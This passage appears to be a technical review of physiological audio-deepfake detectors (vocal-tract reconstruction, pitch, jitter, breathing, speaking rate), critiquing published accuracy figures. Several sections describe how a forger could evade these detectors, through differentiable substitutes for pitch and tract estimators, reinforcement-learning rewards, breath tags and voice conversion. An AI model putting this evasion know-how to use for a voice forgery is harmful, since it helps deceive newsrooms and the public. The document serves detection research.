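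Cui and colleagues did not retrain any of the three detectors on the new vocoders' speech. AASIST still separated that speech from recordings fairly well without having been trained on it, so a retrained detector would very likely recover much of the lost performance. The forger could then train the vocoder again against the retrained detector. If each round removes a real flaw from the generated speech, as the Fréchet distances tentatively suggest, the defender has fewer flaws left to detect each time.

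Whether the forger or the defender has the advantage depends on how soon a picture must be judged. Carlini and Farid observe that over months or years the defender moves last, because an archive can run a new detector on old pictures that their forgers can no longer revise. They also note that a Twitter post gets half of its attention within minutes. No one retrains a detector that fast, so over hours the forger moves last.

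## Reconstructing the speaker's vocal tract from a voice recording

A physical test might spare defenders from retraining their detectors each time a new voice cloner comes out, because the human throat stays the same. Blue and colleagues designed their vocal-tract test for a newsroom that must decide whether to publish a recording it received of a local politician. The newsroom has no other recordings of the politician, doesn't know which tool a forger might have used, and wants a reason for the verdict.

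### The throat as a row of tubes

The airway between the vocal cords and the lips bends, but most sound waves in speech are much longer than the airway is wide, so the sound depends mainly on the airway's cross-sectional area at each point. Speech engineers have therefore long modelled the airway as a straight row of short tubes. Blue and colleagues give all the tubes the same length but let their areas differ.

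When a sound wave reaches a junction where the airway widens or narrows, part of it carries on and part bounces back. The *reflection coefficient* gives the proportions:

*r* = (*A*<sub>2</sub> − *A*<sub>1</sub>) / (*A*<sub>2</sub> + *A*<sub>1</sub>),

where *A*<sub>1</sub> is the area on the vocal-cord side of the junction and *A*<sub>2</sub> the area on the lip side. If the airway widens from 2 cm² to 6 cm², *r* is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A wave carrying one unit of airflow then sends 1 + *r* = 1.5 units onward and a reflected wave of −0.5 units back. Equal areas give 0, and the value approaches 1 or −1 when one tube is vastly wider than its neighbour.

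Widening from 1 cm² to 3 cm² also gives a coefficient of 0.5, so the coefficients determine only the ratios between areas. To get actual areas, the researchers set the area at the vocal cords to 3.7 cm², which they take as the human average, and work towards the lips using the rearranged formula: *A*<sub>2</sub> = *A*<sub>1</sub>(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). Every calculated area is proportional to that assumed value, and an error in one coefficient changes the area of every tube beyond it.

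The number of tubes depends on the recording's sampling rate. The arithmetic is simplest if sound crosses a tube and returns in the time *T* between consecutive samples, which makes each tube *TC*/2 long, where *C* is the speed of sound. At 16,000 samples a second and 34,300 cm/s, that is 1.07 cm. An average airway is about 15.5 cm long, or 14.5 tubes, which rounds up to 15. Tripling the sampling rate would roughly triple the number of tubes.

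With the reflections at the two ends fixed, the strength with which the row of tubes passes a frequency ω is

|*V*(ω)| = ∏(1 + *r*<sub>k</sub>) / |*D*(ω)|,

where *D*(ω) is a product of two-by-two matrices, one for each junction, containing the coefficients and a delay of one sample. This runs from shape to sound, and the detector needs the reverse. It measures the strength of each frequency in a slice of speech and searches for coefficients that reproduce the measurement. The search starts from a uniform tube, with every coefficient at zero. It nudges one coefficient up and then down, keeps whichever change brings the computed curve closer to the measured one, and repeats this for all of them until the gap nearly closes.

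### From fifteen areas to a verdict

The detector transcribes the recording with Google's speech service, aligns the transcript with the audio, and examines each *bigram*, a pair of neighbouring phonemes in the same word. "Cat" has two, *c* with *a* and *a* with *t*. The detector cuts each bigram into three to seven slices, each 35 milliseconds long and starting 28 milliseconds after the previous one, and estimates 15 areas of the vocal tract for each slice. The slices are meant to catch a fake that gets the individual sounds right but not the transitions between them.

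Blue and colleagues describe two ways to classify a clip. The first records the smallest and largest value of every area in real speech and flags a clip if most of its values fall outside those ranges. This is fairly close to a pure physical test. Their published results, however, come from a faster version that also learns from fakes. For each combination of bigram, slice and tube, they compared the areas in real and cloned speech and kept the combination only if a single cut-off separated the two with precision and recall of at least 0.9. For the vowel and final *t* of "out", the real and fake areas did not overlap and could be separated by a cut-off of 2.1 cm². For the matching part of "like", the areas overlapped, so it was not useful.

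This left 865 cut-offs from 253 bigrams, which make up about 15% of the bigrams in running speech. The detector labels a clip fake if the airway is narrower than most of the cut-offs that apply to the clip.

They took 300 speakers from TIMIT, a corpus in which each person reads ten sentences, and cloned every voice with an open-source tool called Real-Time Voice Cloning. They chose the detector's cut-offs using 51 speakers and tested it on the other 249, joining each speaker's sentences into one clip of about 30 seconds. They report a precision of 99.9% (the share of flagged clips that were fake), a recall of 99.5% (the share of fakes flagged) and a false-positive rate of 2.5%. The detector missed one fake. On single sentences, it caught 92.4% of fakes.

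Those headline figures are inconsistent. The test had about as many real clips as fakes, so a false-positive rate of 2.5% would limit precision to about 97.6%. A precision of 99.9% would need about 25 fakes for every real clip. At least one of the numbers must come from a different threshold or a different way of counting. The false-positive rate matters most to a newsroom, since most of what it receives is genuine. If one clip in a hundred is fake, a detector with this recall and false-positive rate raises about two and a half false alarms for each fake it catches.

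For the syllable "doh", the airway estimated from the cloned voices was roughly the size and shape of a drinking straw. Blue and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in more than 350 bigrams, and across all of them the airways estimated from cloned speech varied much less than those estimated from real speech. A human airway is roughly a straight tube during the neutral vowel at the start of "about", but the clones keep that shape when the tongue should be moving.

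The straw's thinness is weaker evidence than its straightness, because one badly fitted junction beside the vocal cords could make the whole airway thin. A coefficient of −0.86 at that first junction would shrink the assumed area of 3.7 cm² to 0.28 cm², a tube about 6 millimetres across, and the airway would stay that thin if the remaining coefficients were near zero.

### Where the physical test becomes a fitted one

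The 2.1 cm² cut-off for the end of "out" is the value that separated one tool's fakes from one corpus of real speech, rather than an anatomical limit. All 865 cut-offs also test for airways that are too narrow, which is the specific error in Real-Time Voice Cloning's fakes.

As a result, the detector missed all nine clips of Barack Obama and Donald Trump that the company Lyrebird had released as advertising. Blue and colleagues then repeated the selection on those clips and eight real excerpts from the two presidents' State of the Union addresses. All 136 bigrams that the real and fake clips shared now qualified as good discriminators, and the refitted detector caught all nine fakes. They conclude that both tools fail to imitate a human airway, but in different ways.

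That may be right, but the second test was very unlikely to fail, because the researchers don't describe holding any clips back from the fitting. The real clips were also speeches to a large chamber, while the fakes came from a synthesizer. The estimator attributes the whole measured spectrum to the speaker's vocal tract, including any effects of the room and microphone. Every bigram separated real from fake, and a difference in recording conditions explains that at least as well as a difference in vocal tracts.

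The version with ranges taken only from real speech would not need refitting for each tool. Blue and colleagues suggest checking every bigram this way when the defender doesn't know the generator, but warn that it would be slower and would probably need something other than a majority vote. They left it for future work.

They also ran the detector on ASVspoof 2019, which took more than 1,400 hours of processing. They argue that this dataset was never meant for testing deepfake detectors. The transcription software got nearly half of the words wrong, and they propose using such failures as a filter. This filter would catch robotic speech regardless of the vocal tract it implies, but not a cloned voice that the software transcribes accurately.

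### Newer voices

No one appears to have published a retest of this detector on voices from 2025 or 2026. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) calls detection based on phonetics "relatively underexplored" and cites only the 2022 results for the vocal-tract method.

The study closest to a retest is a student poster by Wilkerson, *Audio Deepfake Detection using Reflection Coefficient Vocal Tract Modeling*. Wilkerson computed 16 reflection coefficients for every 10 milliseconds of audio and trained neural networks on them, using ASVspoof 2015 and CodecFake, a 2025 collection of about a million clips from six recent generation methods. The equal error rate was 1.1% on the older collection, 0.65% on the newer one and 1.4% for a network trained on both. As in the 2022 study, the airways reconstructed from fakes were smoother than those from real speech.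 This is useful support because Wilkerson computed the coefficients with linear prediction, a standard technique that doesn't search outward from a uniform tube.

But these networks are learned-artifact detectors with a physical input. Wilkerson trained them on fakes from the same collections that supplied the test clips, and reports no test on an unseen generator. The poster presents the high scores as proof that compression doesn't hide the "underlying physical anomalies" of synthetic speech. The networks could equally have learned to recognize the compression, since it also changes the spectrum used to compute the coefficients.

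Other recent work suggests that the tube model looks in the wrong place. It is anatomically correct only for vowels, and vowels are what synthesizers do best. Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, built a detector that shows how much weight it gives to each type of sound. On three collections, including the recent ASVspoof 5, it relied most on stops such as *p* and *t*, fricatives such as *s*, affricates such as *ch*, nasals such as *m*, and the brief silences before stops. Vowels mattered less. The burst of a stop lasts 5 to 20 milliseconds, often less than the 10-to-25-millisecond window from which a vocoder works, so it comes out smeared. A vowel is a steady repeating wave, which vocoders reproduce well. (The evidence isn't all one way. Sun and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which the resonances of vowels separated real from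 synthetic speech better than measures averaged over the whole recording.)

Bhyravajjula, Pandey and Tang (2026), in *An evaluation study of consonants in synthetic speech*, compared human recordings with 11 synthesizers, three of them recent voice cloners. They measured six simple acoustic properties of each consonant, such as its duration and the slope of its spectrum, and trained a separate classifier for each speaker and synthesizer. Fricatives gave an average AUC of 0.95 and nasals only 0.71, and fricatives also led for the voice cloners. But when they trained on one corpus and tested on the other, the classifiers for fricatives, stops and affricates scored below chance, which means the difference between real and fake tended to reverse direction. This is the same problem as with Lyrebird, on newer voices and with far more data. Synthetic speech still differs measurably from human speech,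 but how it differs depends on the recordings and the generator.

A better physical model might find a difference between real and fake speech that persists. Chhibber and colleagues cite work showing that some fakes have resonances of implausible width. In natural speech, energy losses in the throat usually keep the lower resonances between 40 and 200 Hz wide. The 2022 tube model ignores those losses, so it cannot test whether a recording's resonances fall in this range.

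### What 130 days of training would buy

Blue and colleagues also considered a forger who knows about the detector. They trained 28 models in two experiments. In one they tried to imitate the estimator, and in the other they tried to train a vocoder against it.

In the imitation experiment, the researchers trained ordinary neural networks to predict the 15 areas from the frequencies in a bigram. A good imitation could have guided a generator towards human-looking airways. As a first check, they tried to get the networks to memorize 16 clips. The error should have fallen to about 0.00001, but in the best networks it stalled between 0.1 and 1, and predicting only the first area didn't help. The researchers conclude that a naïve forger would fail. But a network of adequate size can memorize 16 examples of almost anything, so the failure probably reflects a poor set-up and is weak evidence about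 what a competent attacker could do.

The other experiment added the tract estimate to the training objective of WaveRNN, the vocoder in the cloning tool. The training program would generate a whole clip, transcribe and align it, estimate the airway, measure its distance from a stored set of human airways and add that distance to the usual error. The researchers timed this on a single GTX 1080 graphics card and projected the total time without finishing the training. The totals below, in days, are calculated from their time per batch.

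| Stage of training | Seconds per batch | Batches | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vocoder, whole run | 0.50 | 1,000,000 | 5.8 |
| With the tract check, before the speech is clear enough to transcribe | 8.86 | 900,000 | 92 |
| With the tract check, afterwards | 31.52 | 100,000 | 36 |

The last two rows add up to about 130 days, some 23 times the ordinary run. (The paper's introduction puts the increase at more than 26 times.)

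More than two-thirds of that time goes to a 92-day training stage in which the vocal tract estimator never runs. This stage is slow because WaveRNN produces audio one sample at a time, and each test of whether the speech can be transcribed needs a full clip. A forger could skip this stage by starting from a finished vocoder, as Cui and colleagues did against RawNet2. The forger also wrote the script, so has no need to transcribe the audio. The remaining 36 days are an estimate for a graphics card that was already several years old in 2022.

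Blue and colleagues go further and say that a forger would have to spend the 130 days again for every clip, because adversarial examples do not transfer between recurrent neural networks and a fake made for one version of the detector would fail against another. But the experiment trains a vocoder, which can then produce any number of clips. At worst, the forger has to spend that time again when the defender changes the detector. Even then, the stored human airways used as the training target stay valid. If a detector tests the limits of human anatomy more faithfully, a vocoder that respects those limits will keep passing for longer.

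The attack as described would probably not have worked, however much computation it used. Training changes a network by following a gradient, which the researchers' pipeline blocks, and they don't explain how the airway distance would steer the vocoder without one. Adding a number to the error without a gradient slows training but doesn't steer it. The 130 days therefore reflect the time needed to compute the score, and how long an effective attack would take remains unknown.

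The robustness claim depends on whether the missing gradient is a real barrier to attack or a case of gradient masking. Blue and colleagues attribute the missing gradient to the tube formula. But their own estimator adjusts each coefficient slightly and checks whether the error falls, which amounts to measuring a gradient by trial, and it reaches a solution this way thousands of times per recording.

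Others have since computed the gradient directly. Südholt, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Vocal Tract Area Estimation by Gradient Descent*, used the same reflection coefficients and essentially the same formula for a row of tubes, and differentiated it with standard software. A hundred steps of descent were enough to fit a tract to a vowel. Chen, Lee and Sitzmann (2026), in *Reconstructing the Vocal Tract with Differentiable Acoustic Simulation*, extended the idea to moving airways and consonants. In a consonant, air forced through a narrow gap turns turbulent. Older simulators switched the resulting noise on abruptly, which breaks the gradient, so Chen and colleagues replaced the switch with a smooth curve. Their simulator runs about 70 times faster than real time on a modern graphics card. They also trained a network to infer the tract's shape from raw audio in 11 languages, which is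 close to the task at which the imitator networks failed. They did this by checking whether each proposed shape would reproduce the sound.

A vocoder can also have the tube model built in. Subramani, Valin and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end LPCNet*, trained one to predict its own reflection coefficients for each 10 milliseconds of speech. One version of the training objective penalizes the difference between the vocoder's value of log[(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)] and the real recording's. Since (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) equals *A*<sub>1</sub>/*A*<sub>2</sub>, this penalty directly compares the ratios of neighbouring tube areas. Training took 767,000 updates, fewer than the million that WaveRNN needs without any tract check. Listeners rated the final version, which combined this penalty with another, as good as or better than the original vocoder.

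Subramani and colleagues were trying to generate good speech with little computation, not to evade detectors. Their coefficients also capture some of the buzz of the vocal cords, so they don't describe the same 15 areas that the detector estimates. No one appears to have tested any of these systems against the 2022 detector, so evasion is likely but undemonstrated. Chhibber and colleagues mention one finding that might slow an attacker down. In a study of 23 modern generators, the errors in nasals and in consonants such as *t* came from the stage that turns text into a spectrogram, so retraining only the vocoder might not remove them.

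The simulators help defenders too. A model that includes consonants and energy losses would be a better instrument than the tubes of 2022.

### How fast a tongue can move

A reconstructed vocal tract can have a humanly possible shape at every moment and still change shape impossibly fast. The tongue, lips and jaw have mass, and muscles can exert only limited force, so their acceleration is limited. A tongue tip that travels a distance *d* in a time *t*, starting and ending at rest, must reach an acceleration of at least 4*d*/*t*², which is the value if it speeds up steadily for the first half of the time and brakes steadily for the second. Moving 1 cm in a tenth of a second takes at least 4 m/s². Moving the same distance in 28 milliseconds, the interval between slices in the 2022 detector, takes at least 51 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity.

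Speakers cope with this inertia by overlapping their movements, which phoneticians call *coarticulation*. *Teaching Machines to Speak Using Articulatory Control* (2025) describes a program trained to say "please" by moving a simulated mouth. While the tongue tip was still rising for the *l*, the body of the tongue was already moving forward for the vowel. Generated speech is not limited by a tongue's inertia, and Chhibber and colleagues describe a study in which fakes copied individual sounds well but missed the natural transitions between them.

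No published detector seems to test articulator speed directly, and Sun and colleagues list none in their survey. The 2022 detector comes closest, because it examines several slices of each bigram. But it checks each slice against separate cut-offs and never compares one slice with the next, so it would pass an airway that jumped between two acceptable shapes in 28 milliseconds. Speaking rate in syllables per second is easier to measure, but it does not reflect how far the tongue moves.

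A speed test first needs the positions of the speaker's articulators, which sound alone doesn't determine. Working out the movements from the audio is called *acoustic-to-articulatory inversion*. Potard and Laprie, in *Using phonetic constraints in acoustic-to-articulatory inversion*, cite a classic result that infinitely many airway shapes give exactly the same first three resonances, which largely identify a vowel. X-ray films of two people showed speakers using this freedom, with changes in tongue position compensating for changes in jaw opening so that the vowel stayed the same. Südholt and colleagues also found that visibly different tubes could have nearly identical frequency responses.

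Requiring smooth movement isn't enough to recover the speaker's actual movements either. Potard and Laprie reconstructed a glide between two vowels by choosing the movement with the lowest overall speed. The result matched the sound very well but looked nothing like the movement in the X-ray film. It became realistic only when they added phonetic knowledge about where the tongue and lips usually go for each vowel. They note that limits on acceleration need physical constants that are hard to obtain, and a defender with an anonymous recording doesn't know the mass of the speaker's tongue.

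Modern inversion methods learn from data. In *Validating Acoustic-to-Articulatory Inversion with Real-Time MRI*, Piyadasa, Proctor and colleagues (2026) compared a network's estimates with films of the inside of the mouth from 14 speakers. The network estimated eight quantities from the audio, such as the gap between the lips and the place where the tongue comes nearest the palate. The average correlation with the films was 0.643. The network estimated the tightness of a constriction fairly well, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.85 for the tongue, but estimated its location much less accurately, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.48. The errors affected fricatives most, the sounds in which Bhyravajjula and colleagues found the clearest difference between real and synthetic speech.

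The estimated movements were also too small, covering on average 78% of the range in the films. If the timing is right and every movement shrinks by that factor, the speeds do too, and a tongue moving 28% above the limit would appear to be just within it. A defender could correct for this by setting the limit based on speeds estimated from real recordings, but it would then depend on the estimator and its training data and would no longer be a purely physical limit.

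Some inversion systems discard the evidence that a speed test needs. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics*, track six points on the lips, jaw and tongue 50 times a second. Before estimating the positions, they filter out changes faster than 10 cycles a second to remove noise. They also rescale each sentence's movement data by its spread, so the output is no longer in centimetres. Both choices make sense for coding speech, but a forensic tool would have to undo them. Networks trained only on human speech may also map an impossible sound to the nearest ordinary movement, though none of these studies tests that.

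### Speech made from movements

If someone did build a reliable speed test, a forger could counter it with *articulatory synthesis*, which generates speech from the movements of a mouth instead of from a spectrogram. The older systems simulate the physics. In Pink Trombone, a web program that Südholt and colleagues worked with, the user moves a tongue and narrows the airway on the screen, and the program computes how sound travels through 44 tubes. To limit speed in such a system, the forger needs little more than a cap on how far each control may move per step.

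Realism has been the weak point. The program that learned to say "please" needed 60,000 practice attempts for that one word, and the final *z* still faded too early. When Chen and colleagues used their simulated airway to rebuild real sentences, the speech scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of intelligibility but only about 2 on a measure of quality where natural speech scores above 4.

Cho and colleagues get better quality by combining movements with a neural vocoder. They describe speech with 14 numbers, 50 times a second. Twelve give the positions of the six points, and the other two give pitch and loudness. A vocoder trained on 555 hours of audiobooks turns the numbers back into speech that is fully intelligible and close to the original in quality. Piyadasa and colleagues built a similar synthesizer, and transcription software transcribed 7.7% of the words in its output incorrectly,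 compared with 5.4% in the original recordings. The vocoder in such a system is still an ordinary neural network and may leave traces that a learned detector could pick up.

Cho and colleagues also use their system for voice conversion. They extract the articulator movements from one person's speech and use them to synthesize that speech in another person's voice, keeping the first speaker's accent. A forger using this method would only have to read the script aloud. The movements in the fake would come from the forger's own mouth, so they would pass a test of articulator speed.

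## Pitch, breathing and speaking rate as signs of a human voice

The shape of an airway is hard to recover from a recording, but ordinary phonetics software can directly measure the effects of the larynx and lungs. Speech therapists have long used these measurements to assess patients, and several research groups now use them to tell living speakers from synthetic ones.

### What each measurement reflects

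When a person says a vowel, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate. The number of vibrations per second is the *fundamental frequency*, which listeners hear as pitch. It averages about 125 Hz in men and 210 Hz in women. Aalto University's textbook page *Fundamental frequency (F0)* notes that the vibration is never exactly periodic because living tissue produces it.

*Jitter* measures this irregularity in timing as the average difference in length between consecutive vibrations, divided by their average length. If four vibrations last 8.0, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.0 milliseconds, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and jitter is 0.133/8.0, or about 1.7%. *Shimmer* is the same calculation applied to the strength of the vibrations.

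The *harmonics-to-noise ratio* compares the energy in the repeating part of the sound with the energy in the rest, the noise, as 10 log<sub>10</sub>(repeating/noise) decibels. A voice with 99% of its energy in the repeating part has a ratio of 20 decibels, and one with 90% has a ratio of 9.5. Noise from air escaping between the vocal folds lowers the ratio. *Improving Speech Enhancement through Fine-Grained Speech Characteristics* (2022) cites research linking jitter and shimmer to breathy or harsh voices, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio to raspy ones.

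Breath timing reflects the need to refill the lungs. *Articulation rate*, the number of syllables per second excluding pauses, reflects how fast the tongue, lips and jaw can move.

Physiology sets some outer limits on speech, since nobody can talk for ten minutes without inhaling. But there is no sharp physiological line between human and inhuman amounts of jitter. Detectors that measure pitch, breathing and speaking rate therefore get their thresholds mostly from labelled fakes, which makes them learned detectors with physiological inputs.

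### Six measurements and a flattering accuracy

In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) built a detector from six measurements: the average and spread of pitch, the average and spread of the harmonics-to-noise ratio, jitter, and shimmer. They computed these over short windows with Praat, a standard phonetics program, and fed the sequence to a small neural network. Listeners who judge a clip fake most often cite faults in *prosody*, the melody and rhythm of speech. Warren and colleagues expected these faults to outlast the spectral flaws that most detectors use.

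Praat's default settings are designed for human speakers and discard some of the abnormalities in synthetic speech. The researchers therefore trained 2,200 networks with different Praat settings and kept the settings that gave the lowest equal error rate. This means the fakes influenced how the voices were measured as well as where the threshold was set.

On ASVspoof 2021, a test collection with fakes from more than 100 algorithms, the prosody detector had an equal error rate of 24.7%. RawNet2 had a rate of 22.1% on the same clips, and three older baselines had rates between 22.9% and 25.5%. The prosody detector's rate was 4.0% on its training speech and 10.5% on its validation speech, so it also lost accuracy on unfamiliar fakes, which using prosody was meant to prevent.

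The paper also reports 93% accuracy. By its counts, the test set has 589,212 fakes and 22,617 real clips, so a program that always answered "fake" would be right 589,212/611,829 = 96.3% of the time. RawNet2's 95% accuracy is also below that figure. The paper does not make the comparison with always answering "fake".

The paper's other figures show where the errors fall. It gives a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.66, which fit an accuracy of 93% only if they are averages over the two classes. If *f* is the share of fakes caught and *r* the share of real clips passed, then

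(*f* + *r*)/2 = 0.66 and 0.963*f* + 0.037*r* = 0.93,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.95 and *r* ≈ 0.37. These values imply an average precision of 0.60, close to the reported figure. At that threshold, then, the detector wrongly flagged about 63% of the genuine clips. The same calculation gives about 36% for RawNet2.

Warren and colleagues also found that jitter, shimmer and average pitch influenced the network most. In the stretches of audio that most affected its output, real clips had less jitter and shimmer on average than fakes, even though the researchers describe these features as the subtle inconsistencies of human speech. The detector seems to catch voices that are too rough, but roughness can also come from compression or a pitch-tracking error.

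### A robustness test aimed at another detector

To test robustness, Warren and colleagues used RawNet2's gradient to compute small changes to 2,800 clips that would fool it. They capped the change to each audio sample, on a scale from −1 to 1, at values from 0.001 to 0.005. The attack needed 22 steps on average at the smallest cap and three at the largest. RawNet2's accuracy fell to 0.7%, although the added noise was more than 41 decibels below the speech. The prosody detector's accuracy barely changed on the same clips.

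Changes computed against RawNet2 thus failed to transfer to the prosody detector, which is an advantage against a forger who doesn't know about that detector. The paper calls the test an adaptive attack, but it was adaptive only for RawNet2, because nobody optimized a clip against the prosody detector. The noise was also too faint to change the pitch curve.

Warren and colleagues did not attack their own detector because, they write, it "cannot be successfully attacked" by an adversary who uses gradients. Their reason is that Praat traces pitch with a path-finding step that has no derivative. This argument relies on gradient masking, so it holds only until someone builds smooth approximations of the pitch, jitter, shimmer and noise measurements. Elsewhere they claim only that the detector is less susceptible to simple attacks, which the test supports.

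A pitch detector can be rewritten so that gradients pass through it. Praat compares a stretch of audio with delayed copies of itself to find the delay at which they match. At 16,000 samples a second, a match at 128 samples means a pitch of 125 Hz. The match score varies smoothly with the audio, and the gradient is lost only when the program picks one delay. *SwiftF0* (2025), a paper on pitch detection, puts Praat in the same family as a tracker called YIN. Strahl and Müller (2025), in *dYIN and dSWIPE*, rewrote YIN to give a probability to each of 720 candidate pitches instead of picking one. On recordings of singing, the original and rewritten versions both found the right pitch, to within half a semitone, in about 95% of frames.

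Strahl and Müller then started from random noise and adjusted the individual samples by gradient descent until the tracker measured a pitch rising from 200 to 1,500 Hz over ten seconds, which took at most 2,000 steps. An attacker would use the same procedure to give a clip a chosen pitch curve. The smooth YIN's gradients, however, were not good enough to train a network to isolate a sung melody from its accompaniment. A smooth version of another tracker, SWIPE, worked much better for that task.

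The other features also have a substitute. In *TAPLoss*, Zeng, Konan and colleagues (2023) computed 25 voice measurements, including pitch, jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, with conventional software that has no gradient. They then trained a neural network to predict the same values from the sound, with an average error of about 0.15 standard deviations. When they used this network as a training objective for two noise-removal programs, the measurements of the cleaned speech moved 19% and 15% closer to those of the clean recordings. Blue and colleagues failed to imitate their own airway estimator, so these measurements are evidently easier to learn. The objective needs a clean recording for comparison, which anyone training a vocoder already has.

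### Training a voice on a score alone

A forger may not need a gradient from the detector. Developers now often use *reinforcement learning* in the last stage of training a speech synthesizer. The synthesizer produces several versions of a sentence, a rule scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring versions more likely. The rule can be any computation that returns a number, including one with a path-finding step.

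Several published rules already score the quantities that prosody detectors measure:

- *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) rewards a wide spread of pitch. It also penalizes versions whose length strays from the median of the group, because synthesizers trained for clarity tend to slow down.
- Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, reward plausible pauses and penalize unusual durations. Their synthesizer ranked first on a public leaderboard of blind listening tests in July 2026.
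- Li, Silas and colleagues (2026), in *EmphTTS*, train the component that sets durations, so that stress falls on the intended word.
- *VoiceTTA* (2026) rewards a match with the pitch variation of the person being copied.

VoiceTTA divides the spread of pitch by its average, both for the generated clip and for a recording of the speaker, and the reward is minus the difference between the two ratios. If the speaker's ratio is 0.20, a flat clip with a ratio of 0.05 gets a reward of −0.15, and a livelier one with a ratio of 0.18 gets −0.02. The developers wanted to improve speech, not to evade detection, but the method would work the same way if the reward came from Warren and colleagues' detector.

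Warren and colleagues argue that producing natural prosody is an open research problem, and *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) supports this. It found that training a synthesizer only for intelligibility flattened its speech almost to a monotone, and that restoring a conversational melody took about 200 human comparisons in each round of training. A forger who wants to convince a listener faces this problem, but evading the detector is easier, since a clip needs only six plausible values in each window and many unnatural melodies would produce them.

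None of these projects tested its methods on the prosody detector, so it is unknown how far the detector's accuracy would fall. The missing gradient is a poor reason to expect that accuracy to hold up.

### Thirty-six markers and the speed of speech

In October 2026, Staněk and colleagues tested a wider set of 36 measurements: 14 of breathing, 16 of the voice and six of timing, including articulation rate. They pooled 12,198 real and 70,085 fake English recordings from public collections and kept only those longer than 14 seconds. At the usual 8 to 14 breaths a minute, 14 seconds of speech contains two or three breaths, so a shorter clip would give little information about breathing.

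They tried two classifiers. Logistic regression adds up the markers with a weight for each, while a support vector machine can draw a curved boundary. They also held out one pair of related datasets, one of real speech and one of fakes, trained on the rest, and tested on the pair. The equal error rates were:

| Test recordings | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | 27.6% | 21.4% |
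| Same datasets, with the pair removed throughout | 29.5% | 41.3% |
| The held-out pair | 32.8% | 37.8% |

The paper's two main figures, 21.4% and 32.8%, come from different classifiers. The one that did best on familiar data had an error rate of 37.8% on the held-out pair, and it did even worse on familiar data when the pair was left out of training. Because its results were so unstable, it has probably fitted the particular mixture of datasets. Two of the collections contain only fakes, so a classifier can learn to recognize the collection instead of signs that a recording is fake.

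Articulation rate had the fourth-largest weight in the logistic regression, +2.51. If every other marker stays the same, speech one standard deviation faster than average multiplies the odds of a "fake" verdict by e<sup>2.51</sup>, or about 12. The positive sign makes sense because a synthesizer has no tongue to slow it down. But the classifier's fake score rises with any increase in speed, including speeds a human tongue can reach. This marker therefore counts against people who talk quickly, and it doesn't help detect fakes that speak at an ordinary pace.

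Individual weights may also be unreliable. Two closely related measures of shimmer received weights of −4.01 and +3.29, one counting toward "real" and the other toward "fake". Opposite signs like these often occur when inputs are strongly correlated.

Even if fast speech is a reliable sign today, a forger can change it with almost no effort. Xiang and colleagues' synthesizer follows plain-language instructions about speaking rate, so a forger could ask it for slower speech.

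### Detecting breaths

Breathing looked more promising a few years ago, because many synthetic voices had no breath sounds. In *Every Breath You Don't Take*, Layton, De Andrade and colleagues (2024) trained a network on five hours of podcasts to find breaths. They then represented each recording by its breaths per minute, average breath length and average spacing between breaths. They tested this on audio versions of news articles from four outlets, some read by people and some by software.

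Their classifier made no errors on 232 test recordings, 205 synthetic and 27 human, for an equal error rate of 0%. On the same recordings, a large learned detector flagged 24 of the 27 human readers as fake when used as supplied. After further training on news audio, it classified every fake as real. A simple rule that labeled a recording fake if it had no measurable breathing was right about 90% of the time.

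The perfect score comes from only four outlets, however, two with synthetic voices and two with human readers. The training and test sets each had one outlet of each kind, and no outlet appeared in both, so anything that distinguished the two outlets in a set, such as the microphone, would have separated real from fake. The detector made no errors on 27 human recordings, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

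Layton and colleagues expected worse results if synthetic voices began to breathe often. They also describe an earlier study in which voice conversion, unlike text-to-speech, kept the original speaker's breathing patterns. A forger who converts a reading of the script therefore keeps the reader's real breaths, which pass the test.

*BreathNet* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that, during training, uses a breath finder to mark the breaths in each clip and amplifies those moments inside a large speech-recognition network. On In-the-Wild, a collection of celebrity and politician clips from the internet, its equal error rate was 4.70%, compared with 6.16% without the breath component. The full detector's rate on ASVspoof 5 was 4.94%.

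These error rates are far lower than the prosody detector's, but they are weak evidence that breath matters. When Ye and colleagues marked no moment as a breath in the finished detector's input, its error rate on In-the-Wild was 4.71%, and when they marked every moment as one, it was 4.68%. They conclude that the detector's decisions don't depend on the presence of breathing, and suggest that the breath component instead helped the network learn breath-related cues during training. The clips lasted only about four seconds, which is usually shorter than the time between a speaker's breaths. The improvement may also have little to do with breath, since changing the size of the classifier's layers raised the same error rate from 4.7% to as much as 11.1%. Ye and colleagues did not test a component that marked random moments, which would have separated the two explanations.

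Synthetic speech can now include breaths. *NVV-SuperBench* (Xue, Bian and colleagues, 2026) lists eight synthesizers that accept written tags for nonverbal sounds. Three of them, CosyVoice 2, Dia and the commercial service ElevenLabs, have tags for breaths, inhalations or exhalations, and others have tags for sighs, gasps or panting. Xiang and colleagues' system accepts 86 tags, including breathing, coughing and sighing, and can generate up to three minutes of speech at a time. Xue and colleagues tested 15 systems and found that quiet mouth sounds were still a weakness, so generated breaths may be faint or unconvincing.

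Staněk and colleagues' weights also suggest that missing breaths are no longer the main sign of a fake voice. More frequent breathing counted only slightly towards "real" (−0.50), while longer breaths counted strongly towards "fake" (+3.73).

A detector could still test whether the breaths come at plausible places. People tend to inhale where the sentence allows it, and Layton and colleagues propose comparing the position of each breath with the words around it. A speaker takes 24 to 42 breaths in three minutes, so a recording of that length would give the test many breaths to check. But the forger can choose where to put the breath tags, and rewards for pause timing already push synthesizers towards plausible places.

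### Real voices that measure as fake

A detector that relies on normal ranges will make its mistakes on people whose voices fall outside them. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that their detector could misclassify people who speak in a monotone or have a speech disorder. This risk arises because their method treats a deepfake as a kind of speech pathology and measures it with features that clinicians use to find abnormal voices.

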